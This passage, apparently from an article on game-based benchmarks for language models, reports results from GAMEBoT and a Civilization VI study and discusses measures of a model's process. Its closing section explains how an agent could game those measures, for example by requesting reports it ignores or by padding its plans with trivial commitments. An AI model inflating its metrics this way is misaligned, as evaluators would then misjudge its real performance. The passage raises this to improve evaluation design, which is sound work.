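Evaluators can avoid some of these problems by asking questions with definite answers. *GAMEBoT* (Lin, Roberts and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 language models on eight games, including Othello, Connect Four, poker and the arcade game Pong. Each pair of models played 20 matches of each game. Before every move, the models had to answer two or three questions about the position, and a program checked their answers. In Connect Four, for example, they had to identify any immediate winning moves for themselves and their opponent.

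Each model received an outcome score from −1 to 1 and a reasoning score from 0 to 1. For games that end in a win, loss or draw, the outcome score was

(wins − losses) / matches.

The reasoning score averaged results across the questions. Some questions were graded by plain accuracy, and others by a measure that stops a model from scoring well by always giving the most common answer.

Models that reasoned better usually won more. Across the 17 models, the correlation between reasoning and outcome scores, each averaged over all eight games, was about 0.92. GPT-4o ranked first on both, with 0.52 for reasoning and 0.42 for outcomes. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores do not show how current models would do.

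Reasoning and outcome scores sometimes diverged. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best reasoning score in Pong, 0.97, but an outcome score of only 0.12. It predicted correctly where the ball would go but centred its paddle there, although the instructions recommended using the paddle's corner. Because the game skipped frames, the paddle sometimes moved back and forth around the right spot and missed. In poker, Llama-3.1-70B occasionally rated a modest hand as very strong and bet all its chips. A reasoning score counts that as one wrong answer however many chips are lost, while average loss would weight the error by the amount lost.

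Some of the questions also measured how well a model followed the required format. In a later test on Connect Four, DeepSeek-R1 tied 8–8 with OpenAI's o1-preview but scored only 0.176 for reasoning, while o1-preview scored 0.854. Lin and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 often hesitated, reconsidered and failed to state its answers as instructed. Its low score is therefore poor evidence that it misunderstood the position.

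Asking the questions can change how a model plays. GPT-4o with the guiding questions and strategic advice beat GPT-4o without them in 18 of 20 games of noughts and crosses. The benchmark measures play with this help, and a model might reason differently without it.

### Monitoring and planning in Civilization VI

No engine can provide a trusted value for every decision in Civilization VI, so Andrews and colleagues examined whether language models gathered important information and carried out their own plans. Each model played alone against the game's built-in opponents, using Wilkinson's tools. All the models received the same written instructions, which recommended checking every rival's progress towards victory every 20 turns and required a diary with plans for the next five to ten turns.

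A game cost between $31 and $229 in model fees and took two to eight hours. The study had 23 complete games and three wins, too few to tell the models apart. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 played 16 of the games in total and won two. If those two wins had fallen at random among the 16 games, both would have gone to the same model 47% of the time. Final scores did not distinguish the models either, because they varied about as much between games by the same model as between models.

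The first process measure is the proactive monitoring rate:

monitoring rate = strategic monitoring calls / all tool calls except routine ones such as ending a turn.

It counts requests for information such as victory progress and diplomatic relations. The average for each model was between 0.96% and 2.13%. Models checked victory progress only once every 30 to 75 turns, although they were advised to check it every 20.

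In all 20 defeats, a check would have revealed a rival's threat at least 20 turns before the end. In eight of them (40%), the model made no check during the last 20 turns. That is about what one would expect if models checked at a steady pace regardless of the danger. A model that checks every 30 turns will miss a given 20-turn period a third of the time, and one that checks every 75 turns will miss it 73% of the time. Andrews and colleagues also found no rise in overall monitoring towards the end of games.

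The second measure, which they call RAG@10, tracks commitments in the diary, such as founding a second city. It gives full credit for a commitment that the model carries out within ten turns and half credit for one it partly carries out:

RAG@10 = (completed + ½ × partly completed) / all commitments.

If four of ten commitments are complete and three are partly complete, the result is 55%. The table shows the same measure over 5, 10 and 20 turns.

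| Model | Games | Wins | Defeats with no late check | 5 turns | 10 turns | 20 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 3 of 6 | 33.6% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 | 1 of 5 | 50.0% | 65.8% | 68.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | 0 | 4 of 8 | 44.1% | 63.2% | 66.9% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 of 1 | – | – | – |

Allowing more time helped, but after 20 turns the models still had not carried out 27.5% of their commitments, even in part. The figures come from 142 commitments in 13 games, which the researchers did not select at random. The uncertainty ranges for the three models overlap.

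A low RAG@10 figure does not always mean poor play. If a model plans to found a city and a rival takes the site first, the model should change its plan, but RAG@10 counts this as a failure. Claude had the lowest figure and two of the three wins. That is too little evidence to show that following plans is unhelpful, but it does not support the idea that a higher figure means better play.

Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted and labelled the commitments, including those of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the same family that it could have favoured. One of the researchers independently labelled 100 commitments and agreed with Haiku on 92% of them. Opus's low result also gives no sign of favouritism, though Andrews and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule it out.

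The study also does not show that more monitoring would win games. Researchers could test this by requiring a check every 20 turns in half the games but not in the rest. If checking doubled the win rate from 13% to 26%, they would need about 290 games for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the study's prices, that would cost between $9,000 and $66,000.

### Rewarding the process

Measures of process can fail in the same way as scores once a player has a reason to improve them. Backgammon Galaxy, an online playing site, already rewards one such measure. It gives 50% more rating points to a player who wins the match with a lower error rate than the opponent. Because the bonus requires a win, players have less reason to avoid complicated positions just to keep their error rate low.

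Total loss would be a safe training reward if the engine's evaluations were perfect, because it would amount to reward shaping with the ideal potential. With an imperfect engine, an agent could learn to seek positions that the engine overvalues.

Average error is easier to exploit than total error. A chess player who loses 300 centipawns over 30 moves averages 10 per move. If the player then shuffles pieces in a drawn position for another 30 moves without a mistake, the average falls to 5. Excluding trivial decisions, as PR does, reduces this problem, but the evaluator has to define which decisions are trivial.

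The measures for Civilization VI would be even easier to inflate. An agent that makes 5,000 relevant tool calls, 50 of them for monitoring, has a monitoring rate of 1%. If it requested another 100 reports and ignored them, its rate would rise to 2.9%, higher than the average of any model in the study. An agent that carries out three of five difficult commitments scores 60%. If it also made and carried out ten trivial commitments, such as moving a scout one space, it would score 87% without playing any better.
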